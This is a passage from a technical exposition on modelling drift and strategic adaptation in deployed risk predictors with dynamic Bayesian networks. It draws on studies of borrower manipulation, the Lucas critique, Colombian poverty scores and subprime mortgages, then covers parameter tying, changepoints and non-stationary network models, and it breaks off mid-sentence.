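Suppose that, for applicants with given finances and score, the risk of default is 5% plus one percentage point for each point of unemployment. If unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, the risk rises from 9% to 13%. A bank that ties $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ across both periods estimates a single risk for these applicants, which is wrong in both periods. But if it adds the unemployment rate $E_t$ as a parent of the outcome, it can tie $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y,E)$, because the relationship between unemployment and default risk has not changed.

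Leaving out age or season can also make a stable mechanism appear to change. If a hospital's patients get older and its risk score leaves out age, readmissions rise among patients with the same recorded features. Adding age as a parent of readmission removes that change. Because seasons recur, a hospital can estimate the winter risk from several past winters and apply it to the next one.

Because calendar time never recurs, a modeller who makes the slice number $t$ a parent and gives each value its own distribution can estimate the distribution for slice 7 only from that slice's data. This is equivalent to using the untied parameter $\phi^Y_7$, and after twelve slices the model still has no estimate for the thirteenth. If the modeller instead assumes that the log-odds of default rise by the same amount every quarter, the model needs only one additional parameter, which all slices share. The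 modeller can test this assumption against past data, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

Recording the cause still leaves problems. Like the predictor's parameters, the unemployment rate is the same for everyone in a slice, so twelve quarters supply at most twelve values. If interest rates rose in the same quarters as unemployment, the bank may be unable to separate the two effects. To forecast with the enlarged mechanism, the bank must also forecast unemployment. Some causes, such as a slow change in attitudes to debt, leave no record, so the modeller has to let the mechanism vary or accept the error from tying it.

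### Delayed response

A fixed distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$ assumes that the population reacts fully to a new predictor within one slice. The transition map mentioned earlier, which also takes the previous distribution into account, does not. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, write it as

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the joint distribution of features and outcomes in slice $t$. The modeller can tie $\mathrm{Tr}$ across slices even though $d_t$ keeps moving.

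In one version, a fixed share $\delta$ of the population responds in each slice and everyone else stays as they were:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)=(1-\delta)\,d_{t-1}+\delta\,\mathcal D(\theta_t).$$

Here $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution that would result if everyone had responded. While one version stays in use, the remaining gap shrinks by a fraction $\delta$ in each slice. Suppose 10% of borrowers default under the old version, 16% would default once everyone had responded to the new one, and $\delta=0.25$. The default rate is then 11.5% in the first slice under the new version, 12.6% in the second and 13.5% in the third. An analyst who assumes an immediate response will mistake the first 1.5-point rise for the whole effect and later report the rest as drift.

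The analyst can use the transition map to calculate the full effect after two slices. The default rate rose by 1.5 points and then by 1.125, so the second rise was 0.75 times the first, which gives $\delta=0.25$. The first rise was a quarter of the total effect, so the total is 6 points. This calculation is valid only if the bank leaves the same version in place for both slices and nothing else changes the default rate.

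The formula applies when the quarter of borrowers who respond is drawn at random each time. If the same quarter always responded and the others never did, the rate would stay at 11.5% for as long as the version was in use.

Brown and colleagues also consider $k$ equal groups that learn about the predictor at different speeds. Group 1 responds to the current version, group 2 to the previous one, and so on, so the population is an even mixture of $\mathcal D(\theta_t),\mathcal D(\theta_{t-1}),\dots,\mathcal D(\theta_{t-k+1})$. With three groups and the same 10% and 16%, the rate rises to 12%, then 14%, then 16%, where it stays. The modeller can keep the mechanism constant by making the last $k$ versions parents of the features, which requires only a log of what the bank deployed and when.

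In a third version, each predictor $\theta$ has a matrix $A_\theta$ of transition probabilities, and $\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta)=A_\theta d$. This corresponds to an arrow from a person's features in one slice to the same person's features in the next. Estimating the matrix directly requires records of the same people in successive slices. A credit-card issuer has these records, but a lender that sees each applicant once does not and would have to rely on a simpler form such as the fixed share.

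A population can fail to settle even when its transition map is constant. In an example from Brown and colleagues, every outcome in a slice is the same number $d$, and the next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the outcome settles at 4 if the institution keeps predicting $\theta=1$. If the institution instead retrains after every slice with squared error, it always predicts the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the one before. Starting from 1, the outcomes are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit. Without the memory term $\varepsilon d$, retraining would converge to 2.5. In this example, retraining converges only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 with the memory term, or below 1 without it.

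The state can contain anything, so a modeller could also put a clock in it. Brown and colleagues mention a simple trick for encoding time in their transition function. Including a clock makes any sequence of maps formally a single map, but it has the same drawback as making the slice number a parent.

### Strategic adaptation as a best response

To predict how people will adapt to a rule, a modeller can write down what they gain and what it costs them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, do this for a linear predictor. Consider one feature, say the number of mobile-money transfers a person makes in a month, and let $u$ be the number the person would make if nobody were scoring it. Suppose the predictor gives the feature a weight of $\theta$ and each point of the score is worth $b$ to the person. Making $a$ extra transfers then gains $b\theta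 a$. If the cost is $\tfrac12ca^2$, so that each extra transfer is more trouble than the last, the person maximises

$$b\theta a-\tfrac12ca^2 .$$

Setting the derivative $b\theta-ca$ to zero gives $a=b\theta/c$, so the bank observes $x=u+b\theta/c$. With several features, $\theta$ becomes a vector and the costs become a matrix $C$, whose off-diagonal entries allow for one kind of manipulation making another easier or harder. The best response is

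$$x=u+b\,C^{-1}\theta .$$

Björkegren and colleagues measure scores in units of the person's benefit, so that $b=1$. They also divide the cost matrix by a personal factor $\gamma_i$, which lets some people be better at gaming than others.

Tying the response function means using the same $b$, $C$ and distribution of $\gamma_i$ in every slice. The predictor can change between slices because $\theta$ is an input to the function, but the cost, the incentive and people's knowledge of the rule must stay fixed. An app that automates transfers might halve the cost $c$ and so double the response. A bank that doubles the loan attached to each point doubles the incentive $b$. These two changes have identical effects on the features, so feature data alone can't show which one occurred. People who don't know $\theta$ respond to their beliefs about it, and those beliefs can change while the rule stays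 the same.

If manipulation is equally hard for everyone, everyone's observed features shift by the same amount, and the bank can correct for this by subtracting a constant. The people scored still bear the burden of the manipulation. Prediction gets worse when manipulation is easier for some people than for others. Suppose half of all applicants naturally make 10 transfers and default at 4%, and the other half naturally make 4 and default at 20%. Once transfers count toward the score, half of the second group, who find it easy, make 6 more, while nobody else changes. Applicants with 10 transfers now default at 9.3% instead of 4%, because a third of them are imitators. The relation between default and natural behaviour $u$ is the same as before, so a network that includes $u$ as a hidden variable can keep the outcome mechanism tied.

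This assumes that manipulation does not affect the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues exclude features that cause the outcome, as when a student prepares for a test by studying and learns the subject. When a feature does cause the outcome, the outcome mechanism also needs the adapted feature as a parent.

Ordinary retraining can fail even when manipulation costs stay constant. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods can fail, the most predictive feature is also the easiest to manipulate. A regression fitted to unmanipulated data has a squared error of 0.27 on that data and 3,961 once people respond. Retraining on all past data reduces the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and it reaches 1.96 after a thousand published rules. Retraining only on the latest slice alternates between rules that put high and low weight on the easily manipulated feature.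 A method that is given the correct costs and accounts for the response in advance has an error of 1.94 with its first rule. If the costs are wrong by a factor of two and the method leaves out how one manipulation affects another, the error is 10.8.

### Measuring the cost of manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues tested the model in Kenya with 1,557 smartphone owners. They could not legally make loans to research subjects, so they built an app that recorded phone use, as digital lenders' apps do, and paid people according to their behaviour. In some weeks they recorded participants' natural behaviour, with no incentive to change it. In others, they randomly assigned a reward for one behaviour, such as three shillings for each text message sent. Later they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them in a certain way, such as having a high income.

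Their equation for behaviour in week $t$ combines a tied and an untied part:

$$x_{it}=u_i+\mu_t+C_i^{-1}\theta_{it}+\text{noise}.$$

The shift $\mu_t$ is the same for everyone and takes a new value each week, so it absorbs exogenous drift. The costs $C_i$ stay fixed across weeks. Both are identifiable because different people faced different rewards in the same week.

The costs varied widely between behaviours. The appendix to a new version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), puts the cost parameter at about 0.035 US cents per squared action for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. By the formula above, a reward of one cent per action induces about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Costs also differed between people. In the 2020 version, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier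 than someone at the 10th.

The researchers showed a random subset of participants the formula, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviours. In the 2020 version, this disclosure reduced the performance of standard decision rules by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for rules that allowed for manipulation. So a response function estimated while a rule is secret will be wrong once the rule is public.

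The experiment is better evidence about manipulation than about credit scoring, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with. Participants also took part for only about 16 weeks, and people who depend on a score for years may discover easier ways to manipulate it, which would lower $C$. To approximate this learning, Björkegren and colleagues asked focus groups for the most effective ways to change each behaviour and shared the ideas with participants when they joined.

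A bank that already uses a score can't observe natural behaviour directly, because its customers have already adapted. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate it by subtracting the predicted manipulation. This still requires random variation in the reward for each behaviour, and the result depends more on the form of the model. They also tried replacing the experiment with hypothetical questions, but the answers overstated the cost of sending texts about a hundredfold. Even so, their estimated model of behaviour implied that an income-prediction rule based on these answers would have an error of \$3.64 once published, compared with \$3.88 for a standard rule and \$3.59 for one based on the experimental costs.

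### The Lucas critique

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the same problem in models of whole economies, which were estimated under one policy and then used to simulate another. The equations in such models summarise decisions by consumers and firms, and those decisions depend on expectations, which in turn depend on the policy. If $\lambda$ describes the policy and $\phi$ the parameters of these equations, the modeller has to estimate a function $\phi(\lambda)$ rather than reuse a single $\phi$ fitted under the old policy.

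One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they think their own price has risen relative to others. If they expect average inflation of $\pi$, output relative to its trend is

$$y_t=s\,(\text{inflation}_t-\pi).$$

Take $s=0.5$ and suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years. An economist who regresses output on inflation finds the stable relation $y=0.5\times\text{inflation}-1$, which seems to imply that output would be 2% above trend if the government allowed inflation of 6%. But once sellers expect 6%, the intercept falls from $-1$ to $-3$ and the average gain is zero. The economist could not have seen this shift in the old data, because expected inflation $\pi$ had been constant throughout.

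The slope can move as well. In Lucas's model it is

$$s=\beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\beta$ measures how readily suppliers shift production over time, $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. A more erratic policy raises $\sigma^2$, so sellers learn less from a price rise and respond less to it. But Lucas expects $\beta$ to be fairly stable, since it reflects technology and tastes, and sees no reason for $\tau^2$ to vary systematically with policy.

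This suggests answering the critique by copying the deeper parameters, here $\beta$ and $\tau^2$, and recalculating the behavioural ones for each policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied an early form of this strategy to existing models of the US economy by letting expectations respond to policy, assuming that people form them rationally. The Kenyan study uses the same strategy by tying the costs of manipulation and deriving the response to each new rule from them.

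The reply depends on three assumptions. The modeller must correctly describe what people want and what constrains them. The policy must not change the deeper parameters, which is doubtful for manipulation costs if the rewards for satisfying a rule create a market for services that help people game it. (Econometricians check for this kind of invariance with tests of super exogeneity.) People must also understand the new policy. Lucas stresses that if a government changes policy without announcing a pattern, people learn about the change only gradually, and outsiders can't predict how they will respond. A bank that keeps its rule secret is in a similar position. Secrecy may reduce manipulation, but it also makes the remaining response harder to model.

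A further objection is that policymakers make choices too. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own strategy is open to the Lucas critique, and proposes modelling how policy is chosen. Similarly, borrowers who have seen the bank retrain its predictor every quarter may react to the retraining procedure as well as to the current version. A borrower who expects the bank to stop rewarding transfers next quarter has less reason to make a habit of them.

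Lucas thought that some drift has causes other than people adapting to policy, such as technological change, which he suggests a random walk describes well. He also accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and adjusting the intercepts to recent errors, so the models followed the drift without explaining it. A bank's model can follow drift in the same way if it is retrained often, but low errors under the current rule are not evidence about what will happen under a very different one.

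### Poverty scores in Colombia

The Colombian government began a census of poor households in 1994 and gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. Local governments carried out the interviews. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula for the score.

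Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. If nobody manipulates the scores, there should be about as many families just below 47 as just above it. For each year, they estimated the size of the jump in the density of scores at the threshold:

| Year | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
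|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 47 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The first four estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the others are highly significant. The threshold and formula did not change throughout, so the same rule produced different distributions of recorded features at different times, which no fixed distribution map allows.

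Officials seem to have done much of the manipulation. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had nearly the same answers as another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the respondents in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. The jump was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, as one would expect if incumbents were exchanging eligibility for votes.

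Camacho and Conover explain the pattern with a model much like the one for individual borrowers. A mayor lowers the scores of a fraction $p$ of the families above the threshold, gains votes in proportion to $p$, and bears a cost of $\tfrac12cp^2$. The best $p$ is again the marginal gain divided by $c$. Before 1998, officials who wanted to cheat had to guess which answers would produce a qualifying score. Having the formula made this easy, which reduced $c$. The published version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) also emphasises the role of information and incentives.

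The evidence that knowledge of the formula mattered is strong but indirect. There was no comparison group of municipalities that didn't receive it, and the public was also learning around the same time that an interview alone did not make them eligible. But the main rival explanations fit the data poorly. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but it would not produce a sharp break at exactly 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, show no such break. The interviews also did not shift towards poorer municipalities.

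A modeller could add "officials have the formula" as a parent of the recorded features. That would capture the change between 1997 and 1998, but the jump nearly doubled by 2001 while the variable stayed the same. A better variable would measure how many officials had learned to use the formula, or how much they stood to gain, but nobody recorded either. The government introduced a different formula for a new census that started in 2003, and kept it secret.

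### Subprime mortgages in the United States

A mechanism can also change because the institution that selects people changes its behaviour. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, between 1997 and 2006. Over this period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised, or sold on to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

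A lender can learn things about an applicant that are hard to document, such as a risk of losing their job. Collecting this "soft" information costs money, and investors who buy the loans can't verify it, so they price a loan by its "hard" information, mainly the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender therefore has good reason to collect soft information if it keeps its loans, but little if it sells them.

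Suppose, for example, that among loan applicants with the same hard information, 80% would default with a probability of 5% and the other 20% with a probability of 30%. A lender that uses soft information to identify and reject the second group has a default rate of 5%. If it stops checking, the default rate given hard information alone doubles to 10%, although the probability of default given both hard and soft information is unchanged.

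Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans within two years of issue. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 on. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, which was 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The gap grew to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. Errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, for loans that were large relative to the house price and, from 2003, for loans with little documentation. Soft information should matter most in these cases.

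As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise within the period of low securitisation. For loans with little documentation issued in 1999 and 2000, a model fitted to earlier loans had an average error close to zero. They also found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders were relying less and less on other information.

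Falling house prices account for part of the failure. To measure how much, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. Refitting alone reduced the average error to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Adding house prices reduced it further, to 4.9 and 6.1 points. House prices, a recorded outside cause, therefore explained about half of the error left after refitting. A forecaster at the time couldn't have used these price changes because they hadn't happened yet. Adding house prices made little difference for loans issued from 2001 to 2004.

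Lenders' incentives changed as investors' demand for securitised loans grew, partly at a time when the US Treasury had stopped issuing 30-year bonds. The researchers' default model did not cause the failure, because they fitted it afterwards and no lender had used it. Similar models did play a part, because rating agencies and investors used them to value the loans. The published version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes lenders as favouring loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported ones implied lower quality. This is strategic adaptation by lenders, on top of a change in incentives that no single model caused.

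The causal evidence is incomplete because soft information is by definition missing from the data, securitisation was not randomly assigned, and the dataset contains only loans that lenders sold. But the pattern of errors is hard to explain otherwise. For example, if cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score should have spread out, but they became more alike.

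Adding the soft information would be the natural way to restore a constant outcome mechanism, but only the lenders ever had it. The share of loans securitised each year is a possible substitute, but it provides only ten values and rose almost steadily over the decade, so a model can hardly separate its effect from that of anything else that rose with it. Whether a lender expected to keep a particular loan would be more informative, because it varies between loans made in the same year. Without such a variable, a longer history can make the predictions worse because, as Rajan and colleagues point out, it pools loans that lenders screened carefully with loans they did not.

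## Counting the parameters, and choosing between one shared mechanism and many

Giving every slice its own mechanism would avoid mixing loans from careful and careless lenders, but the modeller would have to estimate each mechanism from a single slice of data.

### What untying costs

In a discrete network, suppose that variable $i$ has $r_i$ possible values and that its parents have $q_i$ combinations of values. Each of the $q_i$ rows in its probability table has $r_i-1$ free parameters, because a row sums to one. The whole network therefore has

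$$K=\sum_i q_i\,(r_i-1).$$

If all mechanisms are tied over $T$ slices, the modeller estimates $K$ parameters. If none are, the number is $T\times K$.

Suppose a hospital discharges 500 patients a month and records for 24 months which of them return within 30 days. The outcome has four yes-or-no risk factors as parents. These have $2^4=16$ combinations, or cells, so the outcome mechanism has 16 parameters if it is tied across months and $16\times24=384$ if it is untied. If patients fill the cells evenly and the risk in a cell is 0.2, an estimate of that risk from $n$ patients in the cell has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/n}$.

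| | One table for all 24 months | One table for each month |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 16 | 384 |
| Patients per cell | 750 | about 31 |
| Standard error of a risk of 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.072 |
| BIC penalty (explained below) | 75 | 1,803 |

A 95% confidence interval for a risk of 20% runs from about 17% to 23% with the shared table and from 6% to 34% with monthly tables.

Real patients are spread unevenly across the combinations. A combination that describes 1% of patients contains about five of them a month, which gives a standard error of 0.18. Making a high-or-low prediction a parent of the outcome doubles the count to 32 tied parameters or 768 untied ones. If the predictor is deterministic and uses only the four risk factors, everyone with the same combination gets the same prediction in a given month, so half of the 768 parameters have no data. Tying helps here because it pools the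 months, and one version of the predictor may label a combination high-risk while another labels it low-risk.

### Letting a score decide

Model-selection scores weigh the better fit of a larger model against its extra parameters. For the widely used Bayesian information criterion (BIC), Scutari gives the formula

$$\text{BIC}=\text{log-likelihood}-\frac{\ln n}{2}\times(\text{number of parameters}),$$

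where higher is better. With 12,000 patients in total, each parameter costs 4.7 units of log-likelihood, so the monthly tables must improve the fit by 1,728 units to win. About 184 of these would come from fitting noise, since each superfluous parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a unit on average. The rest requires real change. By a rough calculation, the monthly risks in every cell would have to vary around 20% with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points.

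That threshold is high, because monthly estimates become more accurate than the pooled one once the risks vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points, the standard error of a monthly estimate. The Akaike information criterion, whose penalty is one unit per parameter regardless of sample size, starts selecting monthly tables at about the same point. It therefore suits a modeller who mainly wants accurate estimates for each month.

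A poor score for 24 separate tables doesn't show that a single table is right. Two tables with a switch after 12 months have only 33 parameters, counting the date of the switch as one. They have a better BIC than the shared table if the risk in every cell changes by about 9 percentage points at the switch.

### When last month's data help

Suppose the hospital wants the current risk in one cell and has $n$ patients from this month and $n$ from last month. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single patient's outcome, which is 0.16 at a risk of 0.2, and let $\delta$ be the change in risk between the months. This month's rate alone has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The average of the two months has half that variance, but it is off by $\delta/2$ because half of its patients faced the old risk. Its mean squared error is

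$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{\delta^2}{4},$$

which is smaller than $\sigma^2/n$ when

$$\delta^2<\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 31.25 patients per cell, pooling is better when the risk changes by less than about 10 percentage points. Even if the risk rose from 20% to 28%, the pooled estimate would typically be closer to the new risk than this month's rate would be. With ten times as many patients, the threshold falls to about 3 percentage points, so larger institutions have less reason to pool.

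But the hospital doesn't know $\delta$. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of 0.10, as large as the threshold, so two months of data from one cell can't settle the question. The modeller needs more slices, more cells or outside knowledge.

Equal weights are also rarely the best choice. If last month's rate gets a weight of $w$ and this month's gets $1-w$, the error is smallest at

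$$w=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{2\sigma^2/n+\delta^2}.$$

This weight is one half if nothing has changed, one quarter at the threshold, and close to zero after a large change. At the threshold, pooling equally and ignoring last month both give a typical error of 7.2 percentage points, while the best weight gives 6.2. Some of the models below estimate such weights from the data.

### Models between one mechanism and many

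The cheapest departure from full tying is to untie only the parts that are likely to have changed. The hospital could keep one table and let all the log-odds in it move up or down together each month:

$$\log\frac{p_{c,t}}{1-p_{c,t}}=a_c+m_t,\qquad m_1=0.$$

Here $p_{c,t}$ is the risk in cell $c$ in month $t$. The 16 values of $a_c$ and 23 monthly shifts $m_t$ make 39 parameters. Because all 500 patients help to estimate each shift, the standard error of a cell's risk in a given month falls from 7.2 points to 2.3. But the modeller must assume that whatever changed the risk changed the log-odds equally for all kinds of patients.

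Another option is to untie the effects of particular parents. Shafiee Kamalabad (2019), in *Advanced non-homogeneous dynamic Bayesian network models for statistical analyses of time series*, gives a linear example with two experimental conditions:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid x_1,x_2]=\begin{cases}\alpha x_1+\beta x_2 & \text{in condition 1}\\ \alpha x_1+\gamma x_2 & \text{in condition 2.}\end{cases}$$

A fully tied model would ignore the difference between $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a fully untied one would estimate $\alpha$ twice, each time from part of the data. *Partially non-homogeneous dynamic Bayesian networks based on Bayesian regression models* applies partial tying to measurements of cell signalling. A search can help if the modeller doesn't know which parts to untie. *Learning Dynamic Bayesian Networks from Data* (Kungurtsev, Idlahcen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for clinical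 data that starts from a fully tied network and gradually replaces parts of it. It did well on synthetic data, but nobody had yet tried it on real patients.

**Changepoints.** If mechanisms change abruptly, the modeller can divide the slices into regimes at dates $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ and give each regime its own parameters:

$$\phi_t=\phi^{(k)}\quad\text{for }\tau_{k-1}<t\le\tau_k .$$

With $R$ regimes, this takes $R\times K$ parameters and $R-1$ dates. The model assumes that nothing changes within a regime and that each new regime is unrelated to the earlier ones.

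Bayesian modellers choose the number of regimes by comparing marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. This averaging penalises unnecessary parameters. Suppose 20 of 100 patients return before a certain date and 40 of 100 after it. If all risks were equally plausible beforehand, the data are about 19 times as probable with two separate risks as with one. If instead 30 of 100 return in each period, the data are about six times as probable with one risk as with two.

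**Hidden regimes.** If old conditions come back, a changepoint model learns them afresh each time. A hidden regime variable $S_t$ allows the network to return to a mechanism it has used before:

$$P(S_t=j\mid S_{t-1}=i)=A_{ij},\qquad \phi_t=\phi^{(S_t)} .$$

In the hospital example, two regimes need 34 parameters, 32 for the tables and two for the probabilities of switching. The model assumes that a small number of mechanisms account for all slices. Once $S_t$ is in the network, every mechanism, including the rule for switching, is tied again, so the modeller can compute the probability of each regime next month.

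**A random walk.** For gradual change, each slice's parameter can equal the previous one plus a small random step:

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,\omega^2).$$

Modellers usually apply this to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Setting $\omega=0$ gives full tying, and a very large $\omega$ gives separate estimates for each slice. The model assumes steps of similar size in unpredictable directions.

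Each month the estimate moves part of the way towards the new observed rate $\bar y_t$:

$$\hat\phi_t=\hat\phi_{t-1}+g\,(\bar y_t-\hat\phi_{t-1}).$$

If the risk in a cell takes steps with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best $g$ soon settles at about 0.24. After 24 months, the estimate of the current risk has a typical error of 3.5 points. Pooling all months equally gives an error of 5.7 points, and using only the latest month gives 7.2.

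**A common prior.** If the slices differ but their order carries no information, the modeller can assume that their parameters come from one distribution:

$$\phi_t\sim N(m,\nu^2).$$

Each month's estimate then lies between that month's own rate and the overall mean, with weight $\nu^2/(\nu^2+\sigma^2/n)$ on the month's own rate. If the monthly risks vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, this weight is about one third. The typical error is 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 for full tying and 7.2 for no tying.

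**Coupled regimes.** Changepoints and gradual change can also go together. Shafiee Kamalabad and Grzegorczyk (2019), in *Non-homogeneous dynamic Bayesian networks with edge-wise sequentially coupled parameters*, describe a model in which the estimated coefficients $\tilde\beta_{h-1}$ from one segment of the data serve as the starting guess for the next:

$$\beta_h\sim N(\tilde\beta_{h-1},\ \lambda_c\,\sigma^2 I).$$

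A small $\lambda_c$ keeps neighbouring segments similar. In the uncoupled version, every segment's prior has mean zero, so the segments share almost no information.

Coupling can do harm if the segments are very different. The model can then only increase $\lambda_c$, which makes the starting guess vague for all coefficients, including any that stayed the same. Shafiee Kamalabad and Grzegorczyk therefore give each coefficient its own on-off switch. A coefficient starts from its previous estimate if its switch is on and from zero if the switch is off. The model learns the switches from the data along with everything else.

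Shafiee Kamalabad and Grzegorczyk tested this on 3,300 simulated datasets from a network with 11 variables and 20 arrows. Each dataset had four segments of five time points, and they supplied the changepoints. They measured how well each method found the true arrows by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect score is 1. When the changing coefficients were not forced to stay similar and at most half of the coefficients were constant, the switches beat full coupling by 0.08 to 0.10. When at least half were constant, the switches beat no coupling by 0.04 to 0.09. The switches did slightly worse than no coupling when almost all coefficients changed, and they tended to couple too many coefficients.

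### Letting the arrows change

The models above keep the graph fixed. Robinson and Hartemink (2010), in *Learning Non-Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, let the graph change instead. Their model has an initial network $G_1$, a list of transition times, and a set of arrows that appear or disappear at each transition. They call the period between two transitions an epoch. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a whole history given the data $D$ is

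$$\log P(D\mid G_1,\dots,G_m,\text{times})-\lambda_s s-\lambda_m m,$$

where $s$ is the total number of arrow changes and $m$ is the number of epochs. The two penalties come from geometric priors, under which each additional change or epoch is less probable by a constant factor. A large $\lambda_m$ expresses a belief that changes are rare, and a large $\lambda_s$ a belief that they are small. All initial networks and all transition times are equally probable beforehand.

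The first term is a marginal likelihood, which for probability tables has an exact formula that depends only on counts. Each variable's counts cover the whole interval in which it keeps the same parents, even if other parts of the network change. A variable's parameters are therefore tied until it gains or loses a parent.

This is a serious limitation for a deployed predictor. If default risk rises from 9% to 13% while the arrows stay the same, the model cannot represent the change. Robinson and Hartemink acknowledge that they detect parameter changes only if they are large enough to alter the arrows. They mainly wanted to understand relationships in data they already had, and were less interested in prediction.

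There are too many possible histories to compare one by one, so the method samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with one history, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it at random, with more probable histories more likely to be accepted. Of its ten kinds of move, five change the arrows, by adding or deleting one in the initial network, adding or deleting a later change, or moving a change to another transition. One shifts a transition in time, and the other four merge, split, create or delete transitions. In the long run, the program visits each history in proportion to its probability. If 80% of the sampled histories have a transition near a given date, the estimated probability of a transition there is 80%.

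The first test used simulated data with ten variables, 1,020 observations and seven epochs, some as short as 20 observations. When Robinson and Hartemink supplied the transition times, the method recovered every network exactly for a wide range of $\lambda_s$. Without the times, it missed two arrows in the first network and placed every transition within 10 observations of its true position. When it also had to find the number of epochs, its best F1 score was 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are found, and 1 is perfect. Most other settings of the two penalties scored above 0.9, but with both set to 1 the method found far too many epochs and scored 0.43. On a larger simulation with 100 variables and 4,800 observations, it scored between 0.94 and 0.95.

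They also analysed the activity of 11 muscle genes in fruit flies at 66 points from embryo to adult. The method found three or four epochs, close to the four stages of development. Nobody knows the true gene network, so the researchers simulated data of the same size to see how accurate the result might be. F1 was 0.95 when the signal was four times as strong as the noise and 0.73 when they were equally strong. With a signal twice as strong as the noise, repeating the experiment four times raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.96.

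### Keeping the arrows and changing the parameters

Grzegorczyk and Husmeier, in *Non-stationary continuous dynamic Bayesian networks*, object that separate graphs for short segments leave too much uncertainty, and that the graph often has no reason to change. They take up Robinson and Hartemink's comparison with road traffic. Traffic differs between rush hour and the rest of the day, but the roads are the same. In their model, all segments share one graph, and each variable has its own changepoints:

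$$P\big(X_n(t)\mid \text{parents of } X_n \text{ at } t-1;\ \theta_n^{(k)}\big),\qquad k=V_n(t).$$

Variable $n$ is in segment $V_n(t)$ at time $t$. Within each segment, relationships are linear with normally distributed noise. The prior favours few segments, allows at most ten per variable, and discourages very short ones. Like Robinson and Hartemink's method, this one samples graphs and changepoints together and averages out the remaining parameters exactly.

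This design fits a deployed predictor better because the institution usually knows the main arrows in the graph, and the mechanisms may change at different times. For example, a hospital's outcome mechanism may change in month 9 and its mix of patients in month 15. With separate changepoints, the modeller can keep using all the data for whichever mechanism stayed the same.

Grzegorczyk and Husmeier compared their model with four others on simulated data from four small networks. Their model found the arrows significantly better in 13 of the 16 comparisons. They also joined four series of measurements of nine plant genes, taken under different conditions, into one series without giving the model the locations of the joins, and it detected all three. In *Non-Homogeneous Dynamic Bayesian Networks for Continuous Data* (2011), they later improved the sampling and showed that the prior on changepoints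 strongly affects the computing time.

These gene experiments typically have one observation per time point and an unknown graph. A bank or hospital has hundreds of people per slice and knows much of the graph, so dating a change should be easier. But it mainly needs its risk estimates to be accurate, and neither study measured that.

### Finding regimes and shared mechanisms together

An institution may have data from several places as well as several periods. Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues (2025), in *SPACETIME*, look for periods and places with the same mechanism. They call a group of similar datasets a context. For a variable $X$ in dataset $d$ at time $t$, the model is

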